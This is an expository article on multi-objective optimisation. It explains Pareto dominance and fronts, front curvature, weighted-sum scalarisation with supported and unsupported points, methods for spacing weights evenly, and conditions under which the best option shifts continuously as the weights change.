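# Optimising for several objectives at once: weighted sums, Pareto trade-offs, and when a mixture of goals explains a system

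## Objectives, trade-offs and the Pareto front

Multi-objective optimisation is the branch of mathematics and decision theory that deals with choosing among options when more than one measure of quality matters. For example, an engineer may want a machine that is both strong and light. Usually no option is best on every measure, so improving on one means doing worse on another. The most common way to choose is to give each measure a weight, add up the weighted scores and take the option with the highest total. Engineers, economists, biologists and machine learning researchers disagree about how well this works, whether an agent with several values has to choose this way, and whether a system shaped mostly by one goal can sensibly count as serving a mixture of goals. These disagreements rest on a few definitions that are easy to confuse.

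### Options and their scores

An option is anything that someone can choose or some process can produce, such as a design, a policy, an organism's form or a trained neural network. An objective is a function that gives every option a score. Here, higher scores are better. Many textbooks minimise costs instead, but the two conventions are equivalent because changing the sign of a function turns one kind of problem into the other (Emmerich and Deutz, 2025, *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making*). For example, a car's price of 3,000 euros becomes a score of −3,000, so cheaper cars score higher.

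With two objectives, $f_1$ and $f_2$, each option $x$ has a pair of scores, which we can plot as the point $(f_1(x), f_2(x))$. The attainable set is the set of all score combinations that the available options can reach. If $X$ is the set of available options, this is $\{(f_1(x), f_2(x)) : x \in X\}$.

Options and their scores belong to two different spaces. Different options can have the same scores, and similar options can have very different ones. Emmerich and Deutz illustrate this with a toy problem whose options are the sixteen strings of four binary digits. One objective counts the ones at the start of the string and the other counts the zeros at the end, so 1100 scores (2, 2) and 1111 scores (4, 0). The sixteen strings produce only eleven different pairs of scores, because some strings share a pair. For example, 0001, 0011, 0101 and 0111 all score (0, 0). Changing a single digit can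 also have a small or large effect on the scores. Changing the last digit of 1111 gives 1110, which scores (3, 1), one point lower on the first objective and one point higher on the second. Changing the first digit instead gives 0111, which scores (0, 0).

### Dominance and the front

Suppose an engineer has four vehicle designs and has scored each for speed and range.

| Design | Speed | Range |
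|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 2 |
| Q | 7 | 6 |
| R | 5 | 5 |
| S | 2 | 9 |

Q is faster than R and also goes further, so someone who cares only about speed and range has no reason to build R while Q is available. An option $x$ dominates another option $y$ when it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one, that is, when $f_i(x) \ge f_i(y)$ for every objective $i$ and $f_i(x) > f_i(y)$ for at least one. The definition allows ties, so Q would also dominate a design with scores of (7, 5), which is equally fast but has a shorter range.

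In no other pair in the table does one option dominate the other. P scores two points higher than Q on speed but four points lower on range, and dominance does not determine whether that is a good exchange. An option is Pareto optimal when no available option dominates it, which is true of P, Q and S but not R. The Pareto front is the set of score combinations of the Pareto-optimal options, here (9, 2), (7, 6) and (2, 9).

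Strictly speaking, the Pareto front consists of scores, not vehicles. *Pseudoconvex Problems in Operational Decision Systems* (2026) calls the set of optimal options the Pareto optimal set, and its image in the space of scores the Pareto front. Looser usage is common (Emmerich and Deutz themselves first apply "Pareto front" to a set of cars). Saying that P, Q and S form the front does little harm, provided nobody concludes that neighbours on the front must be similar designs.

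Dominance justifies rejecting R only in favour of Q. P is on the front and R is off it, but P does not dominate R, and a buyer who needs a reasonable range could sensibly prefer R to P.

Whether an option is Pareto optimal also depends on which other options are available. If the engineer has to withdraw Q, R joins the front, although nothing about R has changed. Emmerich and Deutz make the same point by comparing four cars on price and top speed. A BMW at 50,000 euros and 210 km/h dominates a Lincoln limousine at 60,000 euros and 130 km/h. The BMW, a Ferrari and an old VW Beetle are all Pareto optimal. Ruling out silver cars removes the BMW, and the Lincoln becomes Pareto optimal because only the BMW dominated it.

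Adding an objective can have the same effect. If the buyer also wants a long car, the eight-metre Lincoln joins the front even with the BMW still among the options. Except in exact ties, an extra objective never removes an option from the front, and it often adds others. With enough objectives, nearly every option may be Pareto optimal, and knowing that an option is on the front then tells the buyer very little. The front can also be empty if the list of options is infinite, for instance when a slightly better design always exists. A finite list always contains at least one Pareto-optimal option.

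The idea of a Pareto optimum goes back to Francis Ysidro Edgeworth, who looked in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881) for contracts between two parties from which no small change makes both better off. Vilfredo Pareto gave a similar definition for the members of a society in 1906. *Vilfredo Pareto and Multi-objective Optimization* (Ehrgott, 2012) traces the phrase "Pareto optimum" to a 1950 book on welfare economics and notes that "efficient", "nondominated", "noninferior" and "admissible" mean the same thing.

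### Three meanings of serving several objectives at once

When someone says that a design or an animal's body "serves several objectives at once", the claim can be very strong or quite weak.

On the strongest reading, a single option is best on every objective. In the table, that option would score (9, 9), combining the best speed with the best range. Emmerich and Deutz call this the ideal solution. None of the four designs reaches it, because P has the best speed and S has the best range. When such an option does exist, the front is a single point. The textbook section *Multi-objective Optimization* sets this case aside as trivial because the objectives are then "noncompeting".

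Two objectives can have the same best option even if they rank the other options differently. Suppose a fifth design scored (9, 9), the best on both speed and range. Among P, Q and S, more speed would still mean less range, but that trade-off would no longer affect the choice. Whether two objectives conflict in practice therefore depends on the options as well as on the objectives.

A weaker reading, and the usual one in optimisation, is that the option is a Pareto-optimal compromise. P, Q and S pass this test and R fails it. P is hardly a compromise, though, because its range is the worst of the four. An engineer who wanted speed and had never thought about range would also have chosen P, so P's Pareto optimality for speed and range is no evidence that anyone was pursuing range. Maximising a single objective is sure to give an option on the front unless there is a tie for first place. If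 another design at (9, 1) tied with P on speed, an engineer who ignored range might pick it even though P dominates it.

The remaining reading is that the option meets a minimum on each objective. Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), proposed this as a reasonable rule for a person who has no common scale for their values, such as someone comparing two jobs on salary, climate, pleasantness of work and prestige. The person sets a threshold for each objective, which Simon called an aspiration level, and looks for an option that reaches all of them.

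Suppose the engineer asks for at least 5 on both speed and range. Q and R pass. This result differs from the Pareto comparison, since R passes even though Q dominates it, while P and S fail even though they are on the front. The result also depends on the thresholds. At 6 on each objective only Q passes, and at 7 nothing does. Simon acknowledged that the rule guarantees neither that a satisfactory option exists nor that there is only one.

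Q is Pareto optimal and also passes a minimum of 5 on each objective. Most people probably picture a design like Q when they hear of a good compromise, which makes it easy to switch between these two meanings of the phrase without noticing. Considering P or R makes that mistake less likely.

### How the front curves

Two fronts can have the same two extremes but offer compromises of very different quality. If speed is plotted on the horizontal axis and range on the vertical, better combinations lie up and to the right. The midpoint of a straight line from P to S is (5.5, 5.5), the average of the two extremes. Q, at (7, 6), is better than that average on both objectives.

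A front curves outward if, for any two of its points, some attainable combination matches or beats their midpoint on both objectives. A front, or a stretch of one, curves inward when it lies below the straight line joining its ends, so compromises there score worse than an average of the two ends. For example, if we remove Q from the table, R becomes Pareto optimal, but at (5, 5) it scores below the midpoint between P and S on both objectives.

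The full definition of an outward-curving front needs a continuous range of options, so four isolated designs are not enough. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) gives two continuous test fronts, both stated as costs between 0 and 1. Subtracting each cost from 1 turns it into a score, and both fronts then run from (0, 1) to (1, 0). The inward-curving front comes from the cost formula $c_2 = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}c_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}c_1^2$, and the outward-curving front from $c_2 = \tfrac{4}{3}\left[\tfrac{1}{(1+c_1)^2} - \tfrac{1}{4}\right]$. At a score of 0.5 on the first objective, a straight line between the ends would give 0.5 on the second, while the outward-curving front gives about 0.74 and the inward-curving front 0.375.

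Every point on both of these fronts is Pareto optimal, because moving along either front to gain on one objective always means losing on the other. Curvature describes how much one has to give up for a compromise between the extremes, not which options are dominated. Real fronts can also mix the two shapes or break into separate pieces. According to Emmerich and Deutz, the hardest front for a decision-maker consists of one isolated point for each objective, with the points far apart, which leaves an either-or choice.

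The standard names for these shapes can mislead, because the same front can be called convex or concave depending on whether low or high values are good. Texts that minimise usually call an outward-curving front "convex" and an inward-curving one "concave". *Multi-objective variational curves* (2023) calls a front convex when the region on and above the curve is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points of the region stays inside it. When low values are good, such a curve sags towards the good corner of the plot. Reversing the signs, so that high values are good, turns the same front into a dome, which as a graph is concave. *An Analysis of Quality Indicators Using Approximated Optimal Distributions* (2020) states that inverting a convex front gives a concave one, and vice versa.

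Emmerich and Deutz instead call a front convex if the front and everything worse than it together form a convex set. This test gives the same answer whether higher or lower values are better. Where higher is better, one author can therefore call a dome-shaped front convex, referring to the region underneath, while another calls it concave, referring to the line, and both are right. The terms "outward-curving" and "inward-curving" avoid this ambiguity.

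Rescoring an objective can also change the front's curvature, even if it keeps the designs in the same order and so leaves dominance unchanged. In the table without Q, P, R and S have speed scores of 9, 5 and 2. Another engineer might score the same speeds 9, 7 and 2. The order is the same, so all three designs remain Pareto optimal, but R now sits at (7, 5), above the line from P to S instead of below it. A change of units, such as kilometres to miles, cannot do this because it stretches the whole axis evenly. A scale that stretches some differences more than others can do it, and scores for qualities like comfort or prestige rarely have a natural scale.

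## What a weighted sum of objectives selects

A weighted sum turns several scores into one. Each objective $f_i$ gets a fixed weight $w_i$, which is positive or zero, and the option with the highest total wins. With two objectives the total is

$$S(x) = w_1 f_1(x) + w_2 f_2(x).$$

*ParetoChat* (2026), a paper on a chat interface for multi-objective problems, credits the weighted-sum method to Zadeh in 1963. With weights of 0.5 on speed and 0.5 on range, the four vehicle designs P, Q, R and S total 5.5, 6.5, 5 and 5.5, so the method selects Q.

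Multiplying both weights by the same positive number leaves the order of the totals unchanged. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so most authors make them add up to 1. With two objectives, the first then has weight $w$ and the second has weight $1-w$, so a single number describes the choice. The ratio $w_1/w_2$ is the exchange rate, the amount of the second objective that one more unit of the first is worth. If speed and range each have a weight of 0.5, one point of speed is worth one point of range, and if the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, it is worth four.

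### The touching line

On a graph with the first objective's score on the horizontal axis and the second's on the vertical axis, all combinations $(y_1, y_2)$ with the same weighted sum $c$ lie on the straight line $w_1 y_1 + w_2 y_2 = c$. Its slope, $-w_1/w_2$, depends only on the weights, so increasing $c$ gives a parallel line further up and to the right.

The maximum is the last point of the attainable set that a line touches as it slides outwards from a low total without turning. In the vehicle example with equal weights, the line for a total of 5.5 runs through P and S, but Q still lies beyond it. The line for 6.5 runs through Q, and nothing lies beyond it. At weights of 0.8 on speed and 0.2 on range, the lines are steeper and the last one touches P, which totals 7.6 against 6.8 for Q and 3.4 for S. The engineering textbook chapter *Multiobjective Optimization* gives the same picture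 for minimisation, where the line moves down and to the left. With three objectives the line becomes a plane, and with more it becomes a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a plane.

On a smooth front, a line that touches between the two ends is a tangent, so the front and the line have the same slope at that point. This means that the range lost for a slight gain in speed is just enough to leave the weighted total unchanged. If the loss were smaller or larger, a small step along the front in one direction would raise the total, and the point would not be the maximum.

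### From weights to the front and back

If every weight is strictly positive, the winner is always Pareto optimal. The proof takes two lines:

1. Suppose $x$ has the highest weighted sum and some option $y$ dominates it, so that $f_i(y) \ge f_i(x)$ for every $i$, with strict inequality for at least one.
2. Multiplying each inequality by $w_i > 0$ and adding them gives $S(y) > S(x)$, which contradicts the assumption that $x$ has the highest sum.

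This argument makes no assumption about the shape of the attainable set, but it does assume that $x$ is the true maximum. In *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization*, De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder (2026) point out that finding a true optimum in topology optimization, the automatic design of structures such as bridges, takes a great deal of computation, if it is possible at all. A solver that stops at a design better only than its neighbours can therefore return a dominated design, even with positive weights.

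The second step fails if a weight is zero. If $y$ is better than $x$ only on an objective with zero weight, the two totals tie, as P and the design at (9, 1) did for the engineer who ignored range. No option can still beat the winner on every objective at once, and a winner with this property is usually called "weakly efficient" or "weakly Pareto optimal". A winner with no ties is Pareto optimal even if some weights are zero, because any option that dominated it would at least tie with it.

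The converse, that every Pareto-optimal option wins for some choice of weights, is true if the attainable set is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. A slightly weaker condition is enough, namely that $D$ is convex, where $D$ is the attainable set together with every score combination that is worse than some attainable one. De Weer and colleagues state the theorem under this weaker condition, which essentially means that the front curves outward.

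The proof relies on the supporting-hyperplane theorem. It says that through any boundary point of a convex set there is a hyperplane with the whole set on one side. Let $y^*$ be the scores of a Pareto-optimal option. They lie on the boundary of $D$, because no combination that is even slightly better on every objective belongs to $D$. The theorem therefore supplies weights, not all zero, such that

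$$\sum_i w_i z_i \le \sum_i w_i y_i^* \quad \text{for every } z \text{ in } D.$$

None of these weights can be negative. $D$ contains combinations with arbitrarily bad scores on any one objective, so if that objective had a negative weight, making the score worse would raise the sum without limit. The weights are thus positive or zero, and $y^*$ has the highest weighted sum in $D$ and so among the attainable combinations. (Some philosophers and economists use the same theorem to argue that a rational agent must act on a single weighted sum.)

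A weighted sum can sometimes select a Pareto-optimal point only if one objective has zero weight. For example, suppose the front is a quarter circle that runs from (0, 1) to (1, 0) and bulges outwards. The end at (1, 0) is Pareto optimal, but only the weights 1 and 0 select it. The tangent there is vertical, so a tiny loss on the first objective brings a much larger gain on the second, and any positive weight on the second objective, however small, moves the selected point up the arc.

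The condition holds when averaging any two options gives another option that scores at least their average on every objective. This is often true of problems with a continuous range of options and simple objectives, but generally not of problems with separate, indivisible options. Williams and Cai (2024), in *Insights into Weighted Sum Sampling Approaches for Multi-Criteria Decision Making Problems*, warn that weighted sums may work poorly for planning a salesman's round trip or for choosing sets that together cover a list of items. The condition can also fail in continuous problems. De Weer and colleagues computed fronts for structures with pairs of objectives such as low volume and low stress. Each front consisted of segments from several families of similar designs, and joining the segments could leave gaps and inward-curving stretches. Earlier work in the field had often reported smooth,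 outward-curving fronts.

### A compromise that no weights select

A small example is enough to show how the converse fails. Suppose there are three options, A at (10, 0), B at (0, 10) and C at (4, 4). C is Pareto optimal, since A is worse than C on the second objective and B is worse on the first. With weight $w$ on the first objective, the totals are

$$S(A) = 10w, \qquad S(B) = 10(1-w), \qquad S(C) = 4w + 4(1-w) = 4.$$

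C's weighted total is 4 at every weight. The totals of A and B add up to 10, so the better of the two is always at least 5, and C loses at every weight, including 0 and 1. An option at (6, 6) in place of C would always total 6.

| Weight on first objective | A (10, 0) | B (0, 10) | Option at (4, 4) | Option at (6, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
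| 0.6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The new option wins for weights between 0.4 and 0.6, and ties with B at 0.4 and with A at 0.6. More generally, a compromise at $(c, c)$ wins outright when $w$ lies between $1 - c/10$ and $c/10$. That range covers 80% of the possible weights at $c = 9$ and 2% at $c = 5.1$, and it is empty at $c = 5$ or below.

The threshold is 5 because the straight line from A to B passes through (5, 5). C lies below this line, so a sliding line of any slope moves past C before it loses contact with both A and B. Someone who could alternate between A and B over many choices would average (5, 5), which beats C on both objectives, but that average isn't available to someone who chooses only once. If they need at least 3 on each objective, C is the only acceptable option, and some rules other than a weighted sum do select it. If C is the only compromise, the weighted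 sum switches directly from B to A when the weight rises above 0.5.

*Multiobjective Optimization* remarks that anyone who picks one design from a front has indirectly chosen a single objective. If so, the objective of someone who picks C cannot be a weighted sum of these two scores.

Points on the front that win for some choice of weights are called supported points, and the rest are unsupported. To find the supported ones on a plot, imagine stretching a rubber band around the whole attainable set. The region inside the band is the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains every attainable combination. *Grouping Strategies on Two-Phase Methods for Bi-objective Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) distinguishes three positions relative to this band:

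- A corner of the band, such as (6, 6) when the alternatives are A and B. The paper calls this supported extreme.
- A point on a straight stretch between corners, such as (5, 5) with the same alternatives. This is supported but not extreme.
- A point inside the band, such as (4, 4). This is unsupported.

Each supported point has a set of weights at which it wins. Bachtler (2026), in *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation*, proves under mild assumptions that this set has no holes, so with two objectives it is a single interval or a single value. For the option at (6, 6), the interval runs from 0.4 to 0.6, with B's interval below it and A's above. A point on a straight stretch wins only at weights where the corners on either side of it also win, so the option at (5, 5) ties at exactly 0.5 and never wins outright. Someone who wants only one winner for each weight needs to consider only the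 corners.

Bachtler also proves that maximising the objectives in strict order of priority, using each later one only to break ties left by the earlier ones, always leads to a corner. With two objectives, the two possible orders lead to the two ends of the front, so only points between the ends can be unsupported.

Bachtler notes that definitions of "supported" conflict in the literature. Bachtler's definition allows zero weights, whereas *Biobjective optimization with M-convex functions* (2025) requires every weight to be positive, so the end of the quarter circle at (1, 0) is supported only under Bachtler's definition. C is unsupported under both, and options like it need not be rare. In problems of choosing a combination of separate items, the number of unsupported points can grow exponentially with problem size, according to *Biobjective optimization with M-convex functions*.

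### Why evenly spaced weights give unevenly spaced results

People who do not know which weights they want often try several, spaced evenly from 0 to 1. Even if the front curves outward, the resulting points tend to bunch together in some places and leave large gaps in others. Das and Dennis (1997) explain why in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*. Each weight selects the point at which the front has a particular slope. Where the front is nearly straight, its slope hardly changes over a long distance, so a small change in the weight moves the selected point a long way. Where the front bends sharply, a wide range of weights selects almost the same point.

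The front $y_2 = 1 - y_1^2$, with $y_1$ between 0 and 1, makes this concrete. Setting the derivative of $w y_1 + (1-w)(1 - y_1^2)$ to zero gives

$$y_1 = \frac{w}{2(1-w)},$$

up to $w = 2/3$. At that weight the winner reaches the end at (1, 0), and it stays there for all higher weights. The five evenly spaced weights 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 select first scores of 0, 0.17, 0.5, 1 and 1. The last two weights select the same point, and there is nothing between 0.5 and 1. To get first scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, one would need weights of 0, 0.33, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.67.

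Those weights were easy to calculate because the formula for the front was known. Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, provide a method for cases in which it is not. The name stands for "Sampling Uniformly along the Pareto Front". Their starting point is the speed at which the winner moves along the front as the weight changes. Adding up this speed from weight 0 to weight $w$ gives the distance travelled, $s(w)$, and dividing by the total length gives the fraction of the front covered so far:

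$$\Phi(w) = \frac{s(w)}{s(1)}.$$

If $\Phi$ is known, $N+1$ evenly spaced points require the weights at which $\Phi$ equals $0, 1/N, 2/N$ and so on up to 1. Usually it is not known, because working it out requires the very solutions that one is trying to find. SURF therefore estimates it in rounds:

1. Start with evenly spaced weights and solve the problem approximately for each.
2. Measure the straight-line distances between the scores of neighbouring solutions.
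3. Fit a smooth rising curve through the accumulated distances to estimate $\Phi$, and blend this estimate with the previous one so that errors in the approximate solutions do not throw it off.
4. Read off new weights from the estimate and solve again, starting each solution from the one in the previous round.

Even a simplified round, which skips the blending and uses straight lines instead of the smooth curve, spaces the points more evenly on the front $y_2 = 1 - y_1^2$. The distances between neighbouring points, of which there are five, start at 0.17, 0.40, 0.90 and 0. The round changes the three middle weights to about 0.37, 0.55 and 0.65, and the distances become 0.31, 0.41, 0.58 and 0.17.

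Jiang and colleagues prove that the error in $\Phi$ shrinks by a constant factor each round until it reaches a floor of order $1/N^2$, which is unavoidable when a curve is described by a limited number of points. The proof assumes that every point on the front is supported and that every change of weight changes which point is selected. The second assumption fails for the simple front above beyond $w = 2/3$.

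They also compared SURF with evenly spaced weights in experiments, giving both the same amount of computation. Their most intuitive measure is the largest gap between neighbouring points divided by the smallest, which is 1 for perfect spacing. In Deep Sea Treasure, a test problem in which an agent trades treasure value against travel time, this ratio was about 17 with evenly spaced weights and 1.45 with SURF. In a second problem, which trades fishing against collecting wood, evenly spaced weights already gave fairly good spacing, and SURF reduced the ratio from 1.75 to 1.12. The largest test trained a small language model to summarise Reddit posts, with separate scores for quality and faithfulness to the facts. SURF reduced the ratio from 5.9 to 2.9, but its ratio had a standard deviation of more than 5. The standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean is less sensitive to a single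 odd gap. It fell from 0.65 to 0.30, which is better evidence of an improvement.

Evenly spaced points are of little use if they are not on the front. In Deep Sea Treasure, a different method, which blends already trained models, gave the most even spacing, but its solutions fell short of the front. SURF changes only the choice of weights, so it cannot make a weighted sum reach a point like C. For inward-curving fronts, Jiang and colleagues combined their spacing method with a different scoring rule.

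### How often different scores tie

At $w = 0.5$, A and B tie despite having very different scores, so the weights don't settle which trade-off is selected. Klemenc and Scagliotti (2026), in *Trade-off Invariance for Weighted Scalarizations in Multi-Objective Optimization*, prove that such ties are exceptional. For almost every choice of positive weights, all options that share the highest weighted sum have the same score on every objective. The options themselves may still differ, just as two different vehicles can have the same speed and range. "Almost every" means that weights drawn at random from a continuous range have zero probability of being an exception. With two objectives, the exceptions are at most countable, which means they could be written in a list, possibly an infinite one.

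The theorem needs no assumption about the options or the shape of the front. To see why it holds for two objectives, we can fix the first weight at 1, call the second $\alpha$, and let $V(\alpha)$ be the highest value of $f_1 + \alpha f_2$. Each option's total is a straight line in $\alpha$ with slope $f_2$, and $V$ is the upper edge of these lines, so it is convex. If two options tie for the maximum at some $\alpha$ but have different values of $f_2$, their lines cross there and $V$ has a kink. A convex curve has at most countably many kinks, so at every other $\alpha$ the tied options must have the same $f_2$ and, since their totals are equal, the same $f_1$.

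Klemenc and Scagliotti extend the result to problems that have no best option because a slightly better one is always available. For almost all weights that give the total a finite upper limit, the scores of any sequence of options whose totals approach that limit converge to the same values.

An exceptional weight can still matter a great deal. Klemenc and Scagliotti give the example of a straight-line front, which Emmerich and Deutz's sixteen binary strings also have. The best strings score (4, 0), (3, 1), (2, 2), (1, 3) and (0, 4), and all five tie at equal weights. At any other weight the winner is 1111 or 0000. The balanced string 1100 is therefore selected only at a weight that is negligible under the theorem, and even there it only ties. The theorem also does not imply that similar weights give similar results. With A, B and C, a weight of 0.49 selects only B, and a weight of 0.51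 selects only A.

### Why weights mean nothing without units

Williams and Cai say that a weight denotes the relative importance of an objective. That reading can be badly wrong unless the units are fixed first, because a weight applies to one unit of a score. Suppose someone records the second objective in a unit one tenth the size, such as millimetres instead of centimetres. The scores of A, B and the compromise at (6, 6) become (10, 0), (0, 100) and (6, 60). The options themselves are the same, but at equal weights their totals are now 5, 50 and 33, so B wins instead of the compromise. The compromise now wins only if the weight on the first objective is between about 0.87 and 0.94, whereas before the range was 0.4 to 0.6.

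A weight of 70% on speed can't be interpreted without knowing the units of both scores. The same is true of equal weights, so they are not a neutral choice. Together, the weights and units set an exchange rate between the objectives, for instance 2 km of range for each extra km/h of speed. If a smaller unit makes the scores on one objective ten times as large, its weight must fall to a tenth, with the other weight unchanged, to keep the same rate. Adding a constant to all the scores on one objective doesn't affect the ranking, because it changes every option's total by the same amount.

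A common remedy is to rescale each objective so that the worst available option scores 0 and the best scores 1. This removes the original units, but it makes the exchange rate depend on which options are available, so adding an option that nobody would choose can change the winner. With A, B and the option at (6, 6), the rescaled totals at equal weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, and the compromise wins. Adding a fourth option at (−10, 0), which the other three all dominate, doubles the range of the first objective from 10 to 20, so each of its points counts for half as much. The totals become 0.5 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.7 for the compromise, and B wins.

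Some methods avoid the problem. Das and Dennis (1998), in *Normal-Boundary Intersection*, proposed one that finds evenly spread points on a front regardless of the relative scales of the objectives.

Changing units changes the weights at which each option wins, but it doesn't change the curvature of a front or make an unsupported point supported, so C at (4, 4) loses to A or B in any units. Nonlinear rescoring can do both. Replacing every score with its square root turns A into (3.16, 0), B into (0, 3.16) and C into (2, 2). With weights of 1/2 each, C totals 2 and the other two total 1.58, so C wins. Whether any weights can select C therefore depends on how one scores the objectives as well as on the options.

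## When the best option shifts gradually with the weights and when it jumps

A small change in the weights can shift the best option slightly or replace it with a very different one, depending mainly on the shape of the front. The table shows how the point that maximises $wx + (1-w)y$ moves as $w$ changes, where $x$ and $y$ are the scores on the two objectives. It covers four fronts, each running from (0, 1) to (1, 0).

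| Weight $w$ | Quarter circle, $x^2+y^2=1$ | Polygon with corners (0, 1), (0.8, 0.8), (1, 0) | Line, $x+y=1$ | Inward curve, $\sqrt{x}+\sqrt{y}=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.110, 0.994) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 0.3 | (0.394, 0.919) | (0.8, 0.8) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 0.5 | (0.707, 0.707) | (0.8, 0.8) | every point ties | both ends tie |
| 0.7 | (0.919, 0.394) | (0.8, 0.8) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
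| 0.9 | (0.994, 0.110) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

On the quarter circle, the winner lies in the direction $(w, 1-w)$ from the origin:

$$(x, y) = \frac{(w,\; 1-w)}{\sqrt{w^2 + (1-w)^2}}.$$

Every change of weight moves it, but never far. Raising $w$ by 0.01 moves the winner at most 0.02 along the arc.

The weighted totals at the polygon's three corners are $1-w$, 0.8 and $w$, so the middle corner is best for every weight between 0.2 and 0.8. Two people could disagree strongly about the weights and still choose the same option. At 0.2 and at 0.8, the middle corner ties with one of the end corners and with every point on the edge joining the two, and the best option jumps from one corner to the other as the weight crosses that value.

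On the line, as on the front of the sixteen binary strings, the best option jumps from one end to the other at $w = 0.5$, where every point ties.

On the inward curve, the best option also jumps from one end to the other at $w = 0.5$, but only the two ends tie there. A line with the slope set by the weights is tangent to the curve at $((1-w)^2, w^2)$, but this point has the lowest weighted sum on the front. At equal weights it is (0.25, 0.25), where the weighted sum is 0.25, half its value at either end. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* reports that, as the weights varied on its inward-curving test front, the weighted sum switched between the two ends, while the other scoring rules in the comparison could select interior points.

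Two facts hold for any front. One is that raising $w$ never lowers the winner's first score, as long as both weights are positive. Suppose $a$ wins at weight $w$ and $b$ wins at a lower weight $w'$. Each has at least as high a total as the other at its own weight, and adding these two inequalities gives

$$(w - w')\big[(f_1(a) - f_1(b)) - (f_2(a) - f_2(b))\big] \ge 0.$$

If $a$ had a lower first score than $b$, $a$'s second score would have to be lower by at least as much, and $b$ would dominate $a$. The winner therefore moves in only one direction along the front.

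The best weighted total changes continuously with the weights, even where the best option jumps, because the old and new options have the same total at the weights where the switch happens. Someone who records only the total would miss the jump.

### Conditions that guarantee gradual change

Mathematicians have worked out conditions under which the best option itself, and not just its total, changes continuously with the weights. The main one is strong convexity of the costs. In terms of scores, it requires a constant $\alpha > 0$ such that, for any two options $a$ and $b$ and any $t$ between 0 and 1,

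$$f(ta + (1-t)b) \ge t f(a) + (1-t) f(b) + \tfrac{\alpha}{2}\, t(1-t)\, \|a-b\|^2.$$

A blend of two options must score at least the average of their scores plus a margin that grows with the square of the distance between the options.

Hamada, Hayano and colleagues (2019) proved the central theorem in *Topology of Pareto sets of strongly convex problems*. They assume that the options are all the points of ordinary $n$-dimensional space and that every objective meets the condition above and is twice continuously differentiable. Then each choice of weights has exactly one best option, that option varies continuously with the weights, and every Pareto-optimal option is best for some weights.

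Weights that add up to 1 form a simplex, which is a line segment for two objectives and a triangle for three. The set of Pareto-optimal options is therefore a continuous image of a simplex. With two objectives, it is an unbroken curve or a single point. With three, it is often a triangle, possibly curved, whose corners are the best options for each objective alone.

Mizota, Hamada and Ichiki (2021), in *All Unconstrained Strongly Convex Problems Are Weakly Simplicial*, removed the need for differentiability and gave a bound on how far the best option can move. The argument is short:

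1. Let $a$ be the best option at weights $w$ and $b$ the best at weights $w'$, and let $d$ be the distance between them.
2. Strong convexity implies that at weights $w$ the total of $b$ is at least $\alpha d^2/2$ below that of $a$. At weights $w'$, the total of $a$ is at least $\alpha d^2/2$ below that of $b$.
3. Adding the two inequalities gives $\alpha d^2 \le \sum_i (w_i - w'_i)(f_i(a) - f_i(b))$.
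4. If $K$ is the largest difference between two Pareto-optimal options on any one objective, then

$$d \le \sqrt{\frac{K}{\alpha} \sum_i |w_i - w'_i|}.$$

As the difference between the weights shrinks to zero, so does the distance between the options.

Each assumption rules out a particular failure. The options must form an unbroken range because, with a short list of separate designs, any change in the best option is a jump. Convexity rules out inward-curving fronts. Ordinary convexity still allows a straight front, where many options tie at one weight, and it doesn't guarantee that a best option exists. The function $e^x$, for example, is convex but keeps falling as $x$ decreases and never reaches a minimum. The bonus term in the definition rules out both problems.

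Differentiability affects only how smoothly the best option moves. In *Simpliciality of Strongly Convex Problems*, Hamada and Ichiki (2019) give an example with two costs. The first is $(x-2)^2$, and the second is $x^2$ below $x = 1$ and $x^2 + (x-1)^2$ above it. If the first cost has weight $w$ and the second has weight $1-w$, the best option is $2w$ up to $w = 0.5$ and $(1+w)/(2-w)$ after that. It passes through $x = 1$ without a jump, but its rate of change with $w$ drops abruptly there from 2 to 4/3.

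Hamada and colleagues need one more condition, on the derivatives of the objectives, to show that different weights give different best options. Without it, many choices of weights may give the same best option. In the extreme case where both costs are $x^2$, every choice of weights gives $x = 0$.

### The same choice with three ways of scoring

Whether the best option shifts gradually or jumps can depend entirely on how one scores the options. Suppose a company is building a depot on a straight road between two towns 1 km apart and wants it close to both. Let $x$ be the depot's distance from the first town in kilometres, and let $w$ be the weight on closeness to that town.

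If the costs are the distances $x$ and $1-x$, the front is straight, and the best site jumps from the second town to the first as $w$ rises past 0.5. If the costs are the squared distances, the best site is $x = 1-w$, which moves steadily from the second town to the first as $w$ increases. Hamada and colleagues square the distances, for any number of towns, to make the classic facility location problem strongly convex. Squaring doesn't change which sites are Pareto-optimal.

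Rescoring can also have the opposite effect. *Pareto Set Characterization in Constrained Multiobjective Optimization and the COBI Problem Generator* (2026) points out that raising the convex cost $x^2$ to a power below 1/2 makes it non-convex. With the power 1/4, the depot's costs become the square roots of the distances, and no weights select any site between the towns. At equal weights, for example, the halfway site costs about 0.71, while either town costs 0.5.

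The best option can change continuously with the weights and still change very quickly. If the costs are the distances raised to the power 1.1, the best site moves without a jump, but it is 0.983 km from the first town at $w = 0.4$ and 0.017 km from it at $w = 0.6$. It therefore covers 97% of the road in a fifth of the range of weights. The bound above allows for this, since it weakens as $\alpha$ shrinks.

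Some problems meet the conditions only when one describes the options differently. Jiang and colleagues give the example of an agent that chooses actions at random and is penalised for departing from a reference behaviour. The problem is generally not convex in the agent's action probabilities, but it becomes strongly convex if one describes the behaviour by how often each situation and action occur together.

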